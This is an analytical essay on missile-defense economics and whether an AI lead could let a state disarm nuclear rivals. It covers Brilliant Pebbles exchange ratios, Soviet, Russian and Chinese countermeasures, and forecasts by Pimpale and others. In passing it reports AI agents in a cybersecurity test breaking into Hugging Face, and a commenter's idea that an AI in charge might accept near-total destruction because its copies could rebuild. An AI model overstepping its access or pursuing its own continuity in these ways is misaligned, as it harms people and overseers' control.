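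Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, announced three criteria for missile defense in Philadelphia on February 20, 1985. A defense had to work, survive a direct attack, and be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that each addition to it had to cost less than the offense needed to cancel that addition. Glenn Kent's 1964 exchange ratios measured the same thing. Michael Krepon's essay *Nitze's Strategic Concept* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010) describes the criteria as partly a political maneuver. Officials who wanted a treaty with Moscow knew that the Strategic Defense Initiative could not meet them, and hard-liners could not easily object to such reasonable conditions.

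The best-known estimate for space-based interceptors comes from the laboratory that developed Brilliant Pebbles, Lawrence Livermore. Speed (1990), in *ASATs vs. Brilliant Pebbles*, supposed that the Soviet Union would fire small non-nuclear rockets straight up at the satellites. Speed put each satellite at $2 million, including launch, and each rocket at $500,000, which was double the original estimate. To let its missiles through, the Soviet Union had to destroy only the satellites within reach of them, about a tenth of the total:

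> exchange ratio = cost of a satellite ÷ (share of satellites in reach × cost of the rocket)

That gives 2 ÷ (0.1 × 0.5), or 40 to 1 in the attacker's favor. Counting only the interceptors that could arrive before the engines stopped would lower the share in reach to 1 or 2 percent and raise the ratio to between 200 and 400 to 1. In a war of attrition, where the Soviet Union shot down the whole constellation, the ratio would be 4 to 1. All these figures assume that every rocket hits and that the satellites have no defenses.

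Gregory Canavan, one of the physicists who had proposed the trial constellation, reached the opposite conclusion in *Notes on Space, Satellites, and Survivability* (1991). He wrote that with some armor, maneuvering and decoys, older interceptor designs could make an attack cost 2 to 10 times as much as the defense, and that Brilliant Pebbles would do 3 to 10 times better than those designs. The disagreement is mostly about decoys. If a satellite releases 30 convincing decoys when it detects an attack, a rocket has only a 1 in 31 chance of picking the satellite. Speed examined decoys, maneuvering and defensive rockets, and found none of them clearly worth the money.

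Canavan's argument is plausible, but if cheap decoys can fool a small homing weapon in space, they can also protect the warheads that get past the shield's first layer from the later ones.

The table adds an estimate for China's silo field at Hami, where each extra missile would require another 248 satellites. Speed thought an ICBM probably cost $50 million to $100 million, or roughly $125 million to $250 million in today's dollars.

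| Contest | Cost ratio | Favors |
|---|---|---|
| Rockets clear a path through undefended Brilliant Pebbles (Speed) | 40 to 1 | Offense |
| Rockets destroy the whole constellation (Speed) | 4 to 1 | Offense |
| Rockets attack Brilliant Pebbles that have decoys and armor (Canavan) | 6 to 1 up to 100 to 1 | Defense |
| China adds a missile at Hami, with satellites at $4.3 million | 4 to 1 up to 9 to 1 | Offense |
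| China adds a missile at Hami, with satellites at $22 million | 22 to 1 up to 44 to 1 | Offense |

Speed's rocket prices are probably too low for today. Lair and colleagues think the anti-satellite weapons that Russia and China have tested cost much more. If one costs $30 million, about the price of an American SM-3 Block IIA, China would spend more to shoot down each $22 million satellite than the United States would lose. But clearing a path for its missiles would still cost China far less than the United States would spend to defend against them. The Congressional Budget Office's constellation costs about $172 billion to keep 20 interceptors in reach of a launch area, and destroying those 20 would cost $600 million if every shot hit. China would have to launch its missiles within minutes, before other satellites moved into the gap, and its anti-satellite weapons would first have to survive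 an American strike.

Nitze's test concerns a long competition, but a state planning a disarming strike needs to be ahead only on the day it attacks, so an unfavorable cost ratio does not rule out success.

### Multiple warheads and the 1972 treaty

In the 1960s the Soviet Union began building a missile defense around Moscow. American officials feared that it would grow into a national system, and they responded in part by putting several warheads on each missile and aiming them at different targets. The Minuteman III, with three warheads, entered service in 1970, and the United States had 550 of them by 1975.

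By then the Soviet Union had little missile defense left to overwhelm. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited each country to 200 interceptors, which the two governments cut to 100 in 1974, and Moscow had only 64. Missile defense helped to start the program, but the United States kept adding warheads because they were also a cheap way to cover more Soviet targets, including silos.

The Soviet Union began deploying missiles with multiple warheads in the mid-1970s, about five years after the United States. Glaser and Fetter note that the Soviet strategic arsenal eventually exceeded 10,000 warheads. Each side had responded to a defense that the other never built on a national scale, and the larger arsenals remained after the treaty removed the threat.

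### The Soviet answer to Star Wars

When Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983, Soviet leaders said its purpose was to weaken their retaliation after an American first strike. In February 1985, the Soviets argued that the program would force them to build up their missiles, according to a private note by Kenneth Dam, the deputy secretary of state, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*.

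The Soviet Union's first large response to the American Strategic Defense Initiative was to copy it. Podvig describes this in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, using the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior defense-industry adviser to the Communist Party leadership. On July 15, 1985, the government approved two research programs, one for ground-based missile defense and one for space weapons, to prepare the technology for a possible layered defense by 1995. Most of the projects already existed, and the defense industry had used the American program to justify funding them.

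One Soviet project was Skif, a space-based laser that dated from 1976. Soviet industry rushed a test version to the launch pad, but the government canceled most of its experiments for fear of damaging arms control talks. On May 15, 1987, the spacecraft failed to reach orbit because of a software error. Work on its successor had stopped by September.

The Soviet Union then turned to an "asymmetric response", meaning cheap ways to defeat a missile shield instead of building its own. On October 14, 1986, two days after Reagan and Gorbachev failed to agree at Reykjavik, the Politburo asked for faster work on countermeasures. The military and industry presented two programs in July 1987. One covered missiles with shorter burn times, heat-absorbing coatings, decoys and gliding warheads. It also included a study of giving the heavy SS-18 eight second stages, so that one missile would become eight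 targets while the engines were still burning. The other program covered weapons to attack the American satellites.

The Soviet Union deployed none of the missile countermeasures. It had designed them as contingency plans against a defense that was never deployed, and its next generation of missiles was not due until the mid-1990s anyway. Some of the anti-satellite work progressed further. An improved interceptor entered service in April 1991. Designers had flown another in November 1990 that could be launched on ordinary silo missiles, and as many as 100 were under discussion.

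Podvig found no evidence that responding to the Strategic Defense Initiative added substantially to the Soviet Union's heavy burden of military spending. The expensive projects predated the initiative, and most of the new ones never got beyond paper. This is fairly strong evidence against the claim, made by some Americans, that the initiative exhausted the Soviet economy. Gerold Yonas, the initiative's first chief scientist, has always felt that it played some role in the Soviet collapse, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. Podvig's findings are weaker evidence that the countermeasures would have worked, because nobody had to build them against a real shield.

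### Russia's new weapons

The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. In March 2018 President Putin presented several new weapons as Russia's answer.

| Weapon | How it avoids a missile shield | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Sarmat, a heavy silo missile | Can fly over the South Pole, away from most American radars and interceptors | Successful tests in 2022 and May 2026, with several failures |
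| Avangard, a glide vehicle | Turns in flight and stays below the reach of midcourse interceptors | In service since December 2019, in small numbers |
| Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile | Flies low and approaches from any direction | Many failed tests; Putin announced a 14,000-kilometer flight in October 2025 |
| Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo | Travels underwater | Putin announced a successful test in October 2025 |

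Bowen (2026), in *Restrain and Hedge*, argues that Russia probably developed Avangard and Poseidon to evade American defenses. Poseidon's design supports this, since a slow torpedo that crosses an ocean has few other advantages over a missile. But some of the work began before the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Podvig traces a gliding warhead to a 1987 Soviet project called Albatros. The warhead flew twice in 1990, and Russia tested it again in February 2004 and presented it as a response to American plans. Avangard is probably its descendant. Sarmat replaces the aging SS-18, which a Ukrainian factory built, so Russia would have needed a new heavy missile whatever Washington did. Prestige and the interests of Russian design bureaus probably mattered too.

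Russia's response has been slow. Avangard arrived 17 years after the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended, and Sarmat is only now reaching its silos. *Satellite photos reveal Russia's "Satan II" nuke may have entered service* (Shoaib, 2026) reports an International Institute for Strategic Studies analysis of a June 2026 image of a Siberian silo. The image shows a loading vehicle with its platform raised and no missile section on it, which suggests that crews had already lowered the missile into the silo.

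Russia could still retaliate throughout those 17 years, though. The United States had a few dozen interceptors, and Russia already had more than enough warheads and decoys to overwhelm them. Russia could tolerate delays and failed tests because its old missiles still worked. This case therefore does not show how quickly Russia could respond to a shield that really threatened its ability to retaliate.

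The new routes also evade some defenses better than others. Boost-phase interceptors could hit Sarmat or the rocket carrying Avangard before the southern route or the glider could help. Poseidon and Burevestnik would avoid those interceptors too. Poseidon is a torpedo that would take days to arrive, so it suits retaliation rather than a surprise attack. It would still have to survive the first strike, and an attacker could destroy several at once by sinking their special submarine in port.

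### Why China built the silos

In 2016, Glaser and Fetter cited a forecast that China's 45 or so missiles able to reach American cities would grow to slightly more than 100 by 2030. China instead built 320 desert silos in a few years. US intelligence expects China to have about 1,000 warheads by 2030, up from 620 now. Forecasts can also be too high, and Bowen notes that the Pentagon has dropped its earlier projection of 1,500 warheads by 2035.

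China has not explained the buildup in detail, so analysts have to infer its motives. American counterforce explains the silos better than missile defense does, because attacking them all would require many of the warheads that the United States also needs for Russia. Vipin Narang, a former Pentagon official, has said that the silo fields are meant to upset American force planning, according to Lair and colleagues. Chinese experts have complained for years that American missile defenses threaten their country's ability to retaliate, but the existing interceptors could engage at most 11 warheads, and China could have overcome them with far fewer missiles.

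Other motives fit the timing of China's buildup. American forces had threatened China's small arsenal for decades before construction began, so that threat alone does not explain why China acted around 2020. By then China was much richer, its relations with Washington had worsened, and Xi Jinping had called for a world-class military. A larger arsenal might also discourage American intervention in a war over Taiwan. To the objection that Chinese and Russian nuclear decisions have little to do with American ones, Bowen replies that the pursuit of damage limitation could have spurred both buildups. That cautious claim seems about right for China. American programs gave it a reason to want a less vulnerable force, but they do not account for the force's size, and American restraint might not have prevented the buildup.

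### Attacks on the shield itself

Rivals can also attack the satellites that find targets or carry interceptors. China destroyed one of its own satellites with a ground-launched missile in 2007, and Russia did the same in 2021. According to Lair and colleagues, Chinese diplomats and military specialists have reportedly said they would copy the Soviet asymmetric response, which they called the "Andropov solution".

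Lasers can blind a satellite without destroying it. Russia's truck-mounted Peresvet laser is meant to dazzle imaging satellites while mobile missiles move, so it responds to counterforce as much as to missile defense. In 2019 Russia's defense minister said that at least five mobile missile divisions had Peresvet. China has fixed laser sites and has probably developed a mobile system. Canavan considered ground-based lasers a serious long-term threat because beaming more power from the ground costs much less than launching more shielding.

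American officials also say that Russia is working on a nuclear weapon to put in low orbit. If it exploded there, the electromagnetic pulse and radiation would damage satellites within its line of sight, and particles trapped in the Earth's magnetic field would gradually damage others. One weapon could cripple a constellation costing hundreds of billions of dollars. It would also ruin Russian and Chinese satellites, and putting it in orbit would violate the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Those are good reasons not to use it in an ordinary war, but a government that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would give them less weight.

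Some countermeasures don't require attacking the satellites. Lair and colleagues suggest that China could regularly launch cheap research rockets with exhaust like a DF-31's, so that a highly automated system would waste interceptors on them. If each warhead had its own small engine, a hit after the main rocket burned out would remove at most one warhead. Russia tested this arrangement in 2017.

In early December 2026, Reuters reported that China had tested an orbital weapon of its own. The report, carried in The Straits Times' *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026), cited three people familiar with the test, who said that a satellite called Shiyan-33 fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth in late October. Nobody has said publicly whether the projectile hit. ABC News' *China tested space weapon in October* (2026) cited two sources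 for a test, and the Pentagon said it was aware of the incident.

The public tracking data neither confirm nor rule out the details. The company LeoLabs saw possible signs of unusual behavior on September 2 and October 27 but said it could not clearly link them to the test (Novelly, 2026, *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome*). Independent observers found that the satellite's path lined up with a reported missile launch from Taiyuan on October 31 (Trevithick, 2026, *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor*).

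China would need thousands of satellites for a missile shield, for the same reasons the United States would, so a single test does not give it one. The weapon could threaten American satellites much sooner, and two of Reuters's sources said US officials see it as such a threat. The test also suggests that the United States might have only a short lead in orbital interceptors, or none.

### How long a window stays open

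Several nuclear forces have been badly exposed for a time, though seldom a country's whole arsenal at once.

| Exposed force | How long | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet bombers and early missiles | A few years around 1961 | More missiles, hardened silos and submarines |
| Soviet missile submarines | More than ten years | Longer-range missiles and protected home waters |
| American silos | Ten years or more | Little; submarines and bombers covered the gap |
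| China's few long-range silo missiles | Decades | Mobile missiles, then hundreds of silos |

China's case is the best evidence that a lead can last. Glaser and Fetter wrote that the United States had enjoyed a damage-limitation advantage over China for decades, and China was slow to end it even though many of the remedies were familiar. The vulnerability of American silo-based missiles is a milder example of a weakness left in place. *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, quotes a warning from about 1989 that these missiles had been vulnerable "for some time now" and that no plan to fix the problem had won lasting support. Governments can tolerate a weakness when they think their other forces are enough or an attack is unlikely.

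Outspending a rival to prolong a temporary advantage in damage limitation is more plausible against Russia, whose economy is small and strained by war, than against China. Higher spending also does not guarantee that weapons will be built quickly. Bowen notes that America's next ICBM is four years behind schedule, and that a plant meant to make 50 plutonium warhead cores a year by 2030 will probably not start production until 2035.

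For a state deliberately seeking a window of near-perfect damage limitation, the hardest period may come before its missile shield is finished. The first few hundred satellites would protect very little. Speed argued that the most logical Soviet strategy would be to shoot down each one as it reached orbit, but recognized that doing so in peacetime would be dangerous. The state would need a large enough lead to finish the shield before rivals adapted or attacked, and AI could shorten the time each side needs.

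## Forecasts about superhuman AI: the case that it breaks retaliation and the replies

No state has had a commanding lead in advanced AI, so nobody can observe how such a lead would affect a rival's nuclear forces. Forecasters instead start from known physics, assume a speed of research and a price of production, and work out what a state could build. Outsiders can check the arithmetic, and a good scenario can show that a plan is physically possible. It is weaker evidence of how likely the plan is to work, because the result depends heavily on the assumptions.

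In the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent AI, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, to find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny autonomous drones. Goldstein and Salib (2025) recount this forecast in their Lawfare article *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*. But very small drones can't carry enough energy for a long journey, so the attacker would have to bring them close to every silo, garrison and submarine undetected. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney considers drones that would jam launch mechanisms with small explosions, and expects that potentially dozens of warheads would still work.

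*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) separates two kinds of advantage that AI might bring. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its rivals without disabling their nuclear deterrents, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would disable the deterrents too. The paper suggests that AI might reveal submarines, pinpoint mobile launchers or make a missile defense that eliminates retaliation. It gives no calculations for any of these, so it is more useful as a list of possibilities than as evidence that any would work.

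### Pimpale's scenario

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, makes the most detailed case. Pimpale's scenario takes place between 2032 and 2038, with either the United States or China well ahead in AI. The leading AI can do most programming and routine office work around the clock, but it doesn't have to be superintelligent.

The scenario starts with a fall in the cost of aerospace hardware. In a shorter article, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that most of this cost pays for intellectual work, and that AI could cut the total about tenfold. The evidence includes the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development and 21 to 22 percent on administration, legal work and sales. The remaining 31 to 51 percent goes to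 building and launching the product.

Those accounts alone don't support a tenfold cut. If AI did all the research and office work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut would also require production costs to fall by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Pimpale expects cheaper components to help. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its physical parts may cost only a few thousand. So a tenfold cut is possible, but only if suppliers make similar savings.

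The strike comes in peacetime, when most of a rival's weapons are in known places and only a few submarines are at sea. Missiles from submarines near the coast could reach targets 3,000 kilometers inland in about 10 minutes, while Pimpale expects leaders to need at least 15 minutes to assess the warning and order a response. But the United States now deploys only 1,770 warheads, and Pimpale notes that Lieber and Press's 2006 model of a surprise attack on Russia used 2,890 against 799 aim points. The United States has about 1,900 more in storage or reserve, but Russia might notice if crews began loading them. Greater accuracy would reduce the number needed.

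A missile shield then has to intercept whatever the strike missed. Pimpale proposes three layers: ground-based interceptors that cost about $3 million each instead of $70 million and carry many small kill vehicles, about 100,000 interceptors in orbit to hit missiles in their boost phase, and lasers that sort warheads from decoys. A short laser pulse boils a little material off an object's surface, and the vapor pushes a light decoy off course while a heavy warhead hardly moves. This would be a real advance on passive sensors, because a light decoy can't easily fake weight. A warhead inside a balloon would be harder to identify, since the pulse would hit the balloon first.

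Pimpale estimates that it would take two to five years to get from a sufficient AI lead to a working capability. The main doubt, which Pimpale shares, is whether AI can help with manufacturing and not just design. Factories depend on practical know-how that nobody has written down, and building hundreds of thousands of reliable interceptors would take a great deal of it.

### How far 100,000 interceptors would go

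Pimpale roughly estimated that 100,000 interceptors would be needed, by treating the 10,000 in an early Brilliant Pebbles plan as the number needed to stop one missile and multiplying by a salvo of ten. The sizing formula for constellations gives a much lower requirement against today's missiles. The table applies this formula to a submarine in the Barents Sea that fires all its missiles at once, with interceptors that fly at 4 kilometers a second and leave orbit 30 seconds after the missiles launch.

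| Burn time of the missiles | Interceptors within reach | Missiles the shield could engage twice |
|---|---|---|
| 190 seconds | about 270 | about 130 |
| 100 seconds | about 50 | about 25 |
| 60 seconds | about 9 | about 4 |

In the first row, the shield could fire four interceptors at each of 16 missiles from one submarine. If each interceptor had an independent 80 percent chance of working, the chance of stopping all 16 missiles would be about 97 percent. Pimpale also expects a submarine to fire about one missile a minute, which would help the defense because the satellites move nearly 500 kilometers in that time, bringing fresh ones within reach. Under these assumptions, the shield could stop today's missiles from one missed submarine.

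Faster-burning missiles would change that. Wright's work on coverage gaps suggests the formula may understate the number of satellites needed by as much as a factor of four. If so, and if missiles burn for 100 seconds, there could be enough interceptors to engage only about six missiles twice each.

Pimpale's assumption about the price of interceptors is bolder than the one about their number. Pimpale allows $100,000 to build each interceptor and the same again to launch it, or $20 billion for all 100,000. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate of $22 million per satellite is 110 times Pimpale's total of $200,000 each. But even at a tenth of that estimate, the constellation would cost $220 billion, plus about $44 billion a year for replacements. The United States could afford that, since it spends more than $800 billion a year on defense.

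It might not be able to keep up with a rival, however. In the shorter article, Pimpale imagines an interceptor that costs $100,000 and a missile that costs $1 million, and concludes that building more interceptors would then make sense. The example leaves out the absentee ratio. At Hami, each added missile would require another 248 satellites, or about 1,180 if the missile burns for only 100 seconds.

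| Cost of one satellite in orbit | To match one more missile, 190-second burn | To match one more missile, 100-second burn |
|---|---|---|
| $22 million (Congressional Budget Office) | $5.5 billion | $26 billion |
| $2.2 million (ten times cheaper) | $550 million | $2.6 billion |
| $200,000 (Pimpale) | $50 million | $240 million |

At Pimpale's price, the defender would win a spending race against current ICBMs costing $125 million to $250 million each, which is an important result if the price is right. A tenfold saving wouldn't be enough to win it, and a rival with faster-burning missiles could make the race about even again at Pimpale's price. If AI also made the rival's missiles cheaper, the cost ratio would worsen further for the defender.

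### Five percent and the problem of certainty

Winter-Levy and Lalwani gave the fullest reply to this kind of argument in their interview with 80,000 Hours, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (80000_Hours, 2026). They argued that an attacker would have to find submarines, launchers and silos at the same moment, with no margin for error and no way to test the whole plan. According to 80,000 Hours' summary, even a strike that was 95 percent effective would change little, because the surviving 5 percent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal could still do vast damage.

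Russia's arsenal supports this. Five percent of its 1,596 missile warheads is about 80. Pimpale would answer that the shield exists to catch those 80, and the reply addresses that point less completely because it treats first strikes and missile defense mostly as separate problems. But a shield that stopped 90 percent of them would still let 8 through on average. For a 95 percent chance that none arrived, it would have to stop about 99.94 percent. China is a better target for a surprise attack because it has only about 34 warheads deployed on an ordinary day, and 5 percent of those is one or two.

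Lalwani asks what would happen if someone told the president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100 percent certainty. The president might well doubt it, and the system would also have to identify every decoy with certainty. This is a good argument against expecting certainty, but leaders have never been certain about any war. In a crisis, a leader might accept a 90 percent chance of success, especially if waiting looked worse. Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe a school of thought in which losing two cities is very different from losing 20.

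RAND, a research organization that advises the US government, has published work on both sides of the question. In a 2018 RAND report, Geist and Lohn saw "significant potential" for AI to undermine the foundations of nuclear security, according to the Genetic Literacy Project. RAND and the University of Pennsylvania later published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), in which the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI will give no state a reliable disarming strike or a perfect defense. He reasons that the tasks are too complex, that nobody can test them in real conditions, and that the defender can use decoys, random movement, isolated computers and other ways of delivering a bomb.

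The editors' summary limits the claim about a first strike to a "well-postured" nuclear adversary. A country with every missile submarine in port, as China had in March 2026, may not meet that description. Fearon's argument is strongest when the adversary has dispersed and protected its forces.

### Deception and missing information

Geist has since developed an argument that applies even to very capable AI. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes his view that AI may act as a "fog of war machine", helping armies deceive more than it helps them see. If so, disarming strikes would become less reliable as AI improved.

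Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and 900 decoys, and its own AI has adjusted the decoys' shape, heat, radio traffic and driving patterns until they match the launchers in everything the attacker can measure. Any algorithm that picks 100 targets will find about 10 real launchers. A smarter algorithm would do no better, because the data contain nothing that distinguishes launchers from decoys. To destroy every launcher, the attacker would have to hit all 1,000 vehicles, which would take more than half of America's deployed warheads even at one warhead each.

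A perfect match would be hard to achieve. The country would have to know which sensors the attacker was using, and a single secret sensor or careless driver could reveal the real launchers. Deception also offers much less protection to silos that satellites have watched for years, or to submarines in port. Geist's argument is strongest for forces that can move and whose owner controls what others see.

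Winter-Levy also reports Geist's argument that some of the attacker's problems may be computationally intractable, meaning that the work grows so fast with the size of the problem that even an extremely advanced AI couldn't finish it. Winter-Levy was rightly unsure about going that far. A problem that is intractable to solve perfectly can still have a good approximate answer, and an attacker with spare warheads could use one. Missing information is a more serious obstacle for the attacker than computational difficulty.

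### What faster research speeds up

Pimpale's date for broad automation already looks too late, at least for software. When Pimpale wrote the long version, AI could do one-hour software tasks with 80 percent accuracy, and the trend suggested it would do multi-day tasks in the early 2030s. As of December 2026, the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

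AI research is also accelerating. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate. In the same month, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that, of the research tasks its agents were given that would take a person two to four hours, they completed about 46 percent unaided, up from 23 percent in March. Their success rate ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing code that serves models to users.

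These findings support the first step of Pimpale's scenario and are a reason to expect it sooner. They are much less relevant to the later steps. An AI researcher can run an experiment on a computer and learn the result the same day, while a navy has to test a new sensor at sea to learn whether it can detect a submarine. OpenAI's results were uneven even across tasks done entirely on computers within one company.

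Pimpale acknowledges this limit as Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a job can save no more than the time that part took. For example, a hypothetical submarine-tracking network might normally take ten years, with four for design and software, four for building and laying the sensors, and two for sea trials. If AI did the first part ten times as fast, the whole project would still take 6.4 years. If AI also halved the building time, it would take 4.4 years. That total is within Pimpale's two to five years and is a large saving, but the project as a whole would be far less than ten times as fast.

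In OpenAI's paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine AI making undersea sensing research ten times as fast from 2030. The world would then see a century of progress by 2040, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had its first deployment. They offer this as an illustration, not a forecast, and it is a useful warning to anyone who plans to rely on a submarine design for decades. But a century of research doesn't guarantee a way around the physical limits on sonar, and navies would still have to build and deploy whatever it produced. The former navy secretary Richard Danzig told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it.

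The table sorts the parts of a disarming attack by how much of the work is thinking.

| Task | What better AI could improve quickly | What would still hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| Finding submarines | Sensor design, signal processing, search plans | Laying sensors, sea trials, quieter boats and false sounds |
| Finding mobile launchers | Analysis of images and radio signals already on file | Decoys, tunnels, gaps in satellite coverage |
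| Intercepting missiles | Guidance software, lighter kill vehicles | Factories, rocket launches, the enemy's real decoys |
| Blocking launch orders | Discovery of software flaws | Access to isolated networks, backup links |
| Striking everything at once | Timing, targeting and coordination | No full rehearsal against the real enemy |

Mobile launchers look the most vulnerable to a sudden improvement in software. Winter-Levy says the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read. If AI could analyze all of them well, the United States might know much more about a rival's launchers without building anything, and the rival might not find out. The rival would notice a missile shield or a network of ocean sensors much more easily.

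### A rival with AI a few months behind

Pimpale estimates that the United States leads China in AI by about seven months. If both countries' research speeds up by the same amount, China gets each new capability seven months later. If a shield took three years to build, then for most of that time Chinese engineers would have AI as good as the AI that designed it. They could use it to design decoys and faster-burning missiles and to plan attacks on the shield's satellites.

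The gap might widen, because a stronger AI can do more to improve its successor and Pimpale expects governments to guard their methods more closely than companies now do. But hiding launchers often takes less technology than finding them. Lalwani mentions covering roads with netting, and Winter-Levy adds that a country well behind the frontier could still make its launchers drive faster.

The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a deterrent mainly buys time, which helps only a state able to use that time to improve its forces. On its account, China has its own AI industry and could probably keep an attacker too uncertain to strike. Russia has a much larger arsenal but little AI of its own, so it might lose ground year after year. Small nuclear powers would be easier to disarm or pressure. The essay seems right about who can adapt, but it may be too pessimistic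 about Russia. Pimpale expected Russia to depend on freely available models several years behind the leaders, but in late 2026 the best of these are only months behind. Russia would still have to trust foreign software in its military.

Building the shield in Pimpale's scenario would also make a surprise strike harder. The strike works best when the rival doesn't expect it and its submarines are in port and its launchers in their garrisons. But the shield takes years to build and is very hard to disguise, as Pimpale admits. A rival that saw 100,000 interceptors going into orbit would have good reason to send its submarines to sea and disperse its launchers long before the shield was finished. An attacker could try to keep the preparations secret, perhaps by hiding nuclear weapons in what looks like a data center in space, but a single spy could expose them.

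A threatened state could also prepare to retaliate without missiles. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a weaker state could hide a stockpile of nuclear weapons in a remote place and threaten to detonate all of it, which might cause a nuclear winter that no missile defense could stop. This looks doubtful, since nuclear-winter models depend on soot from burning cities and a remote stockpile would have little to burn. Bombs designed to spread extra radioactive fallout, such as cobalt bombs, are a more plausible threat. Pimpale estimates that they might kill tens of thousands to millions of people in the leading country, depending on how many went off and how well that country had prepared. They would do far more harm to the country that detonated them, so an attacker might doubt that anyone would carry out the threat.

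### Networks and codes

AI could contribute to cyberattacks sooner than to anything that has to be manufactured. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation found that about 700 agents took part. The attack is evidence of what AI can do to a commercial service on the open internet, but nuclear command networks are harder targets. Many are not connected to the internet, and American nuclear warning and command involves more than 150 separate systems.

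Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to affect nuclear command, mostly because it could give the rest of the strike more time. But the attacker would probably need lasting access to the enemy's network, and the longer it stayed, the greater the risk of discovery. Both sides can also use AI to find flaws, and the defender can immediately patch any it finds in its own systems.

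Orders to submarines are easier to interrupt. The United States sends them by very-low-frequency radio, which penetrates only tens of meters of seawater. According to Pimpale, the large transmitters on land radiate about 1.8 megawatts and make easy targets. The backup aircraft radiate about 200 kilowatts, so an enemy might be able to jam them, and in peacetime they would probably be on the ground. Pimpale concludes that an attacker could delay retaliation from submarines, but is much less confident about silos, which can have many buried cables. Delay might not be enough to protect the attacker, since British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that tells the commander what to do if the country has been destroyed.

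Cryptography is another possible weakness. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to recent AI findings in the field and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. They had told the US government about the weaknesses they found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. If AI could break the codes that launcher crews use, an attacker might read the crews' reports and learn where they were. Stopping a launch is harder, because a forged message wouldn't block a genuine one, and a secret code shared in advance and used only once has no mathematical pattern for an AI to break. The statement is therefore better evidence that AI could help an attacker spy on a nuclear force than that it could keep the force from launching.

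### Superiority without a strike

A state might not have to attack. In Pimpale's alternative version of the scenario, the leader builds openly until its rival sees that it can't retaliate and gives in without a war. The leader would bargain from the strength it expected to have in a few years, so its terms could look shockingly harsh given the current gap between the two states. Pimpale suggests it might ask for minerals, access to markets, or the rival's claims to resources in space.

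To get those concessions, the leader would have to convince its rival that retaliation would fail, but the most convincing evidence is often secret. If the leader revealed where the rival's submarines were, the rival would change their routes and look for whatever had given them away. The leader could show off a missile test instead, but the rival could watch it and design around what it saw. The superiority the leader can show openly therefore depends mostly on the parts of its system that are easiest to see and counter.

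The rival may resist even if it believes most of what it hears. Suppose both governments think there is a 90 percent chance that no warhead would get through. The leading state would still be taking a 1 in 10 risk of losing at least one city, and the weaker side might care more than the stronger one if national survival were at stake. Delaney distinguishes between being almost sure of winning and being able to win while suffering almost no damage. Only the second would remove the limit that retaliation places on coercion.

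Wealth and technology haven't secured that kind of obedience so far. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times the economic power of North Korea but can't make it give way on what it cares about most. Goldstein and Salib expect AI to matter more in lesser disputes. A state that led in AI might win wars in other countries, where its rivals wouldn't risk a nuclear war, and still be unable to invade a nuclear power. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes how a state could gain more through a series of small demands, none of them worth a nuclear war, perhaps helped by AI-written propaganda. The weakness of this strategy is that nobody knows in advance which demand will provoke one.

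In the comments on that essay, a reader pointed out that an AI in charge of its own side might accept 99 percent destruction, since surviving copies could rebuild. The essay's author replied that rulers who care less about their own people would also be willing to strike with a smaller advantage. The near-perfect standard assumes a leader for whom losing one city is a disaster, so a decision-maker who would accept heavier losses might start a war with much less protection from retaliation.

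### Acting early, or believing too much

Fear that a rival will gain a shield against retaliation could cause a war even if the shield would never have worked. In the RAND collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not those beliefs are true. A government that thinks it is about to lose its deterrent may act while it still can. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two precedents. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials in the early 1960s seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program. The United States did not attack in either case.

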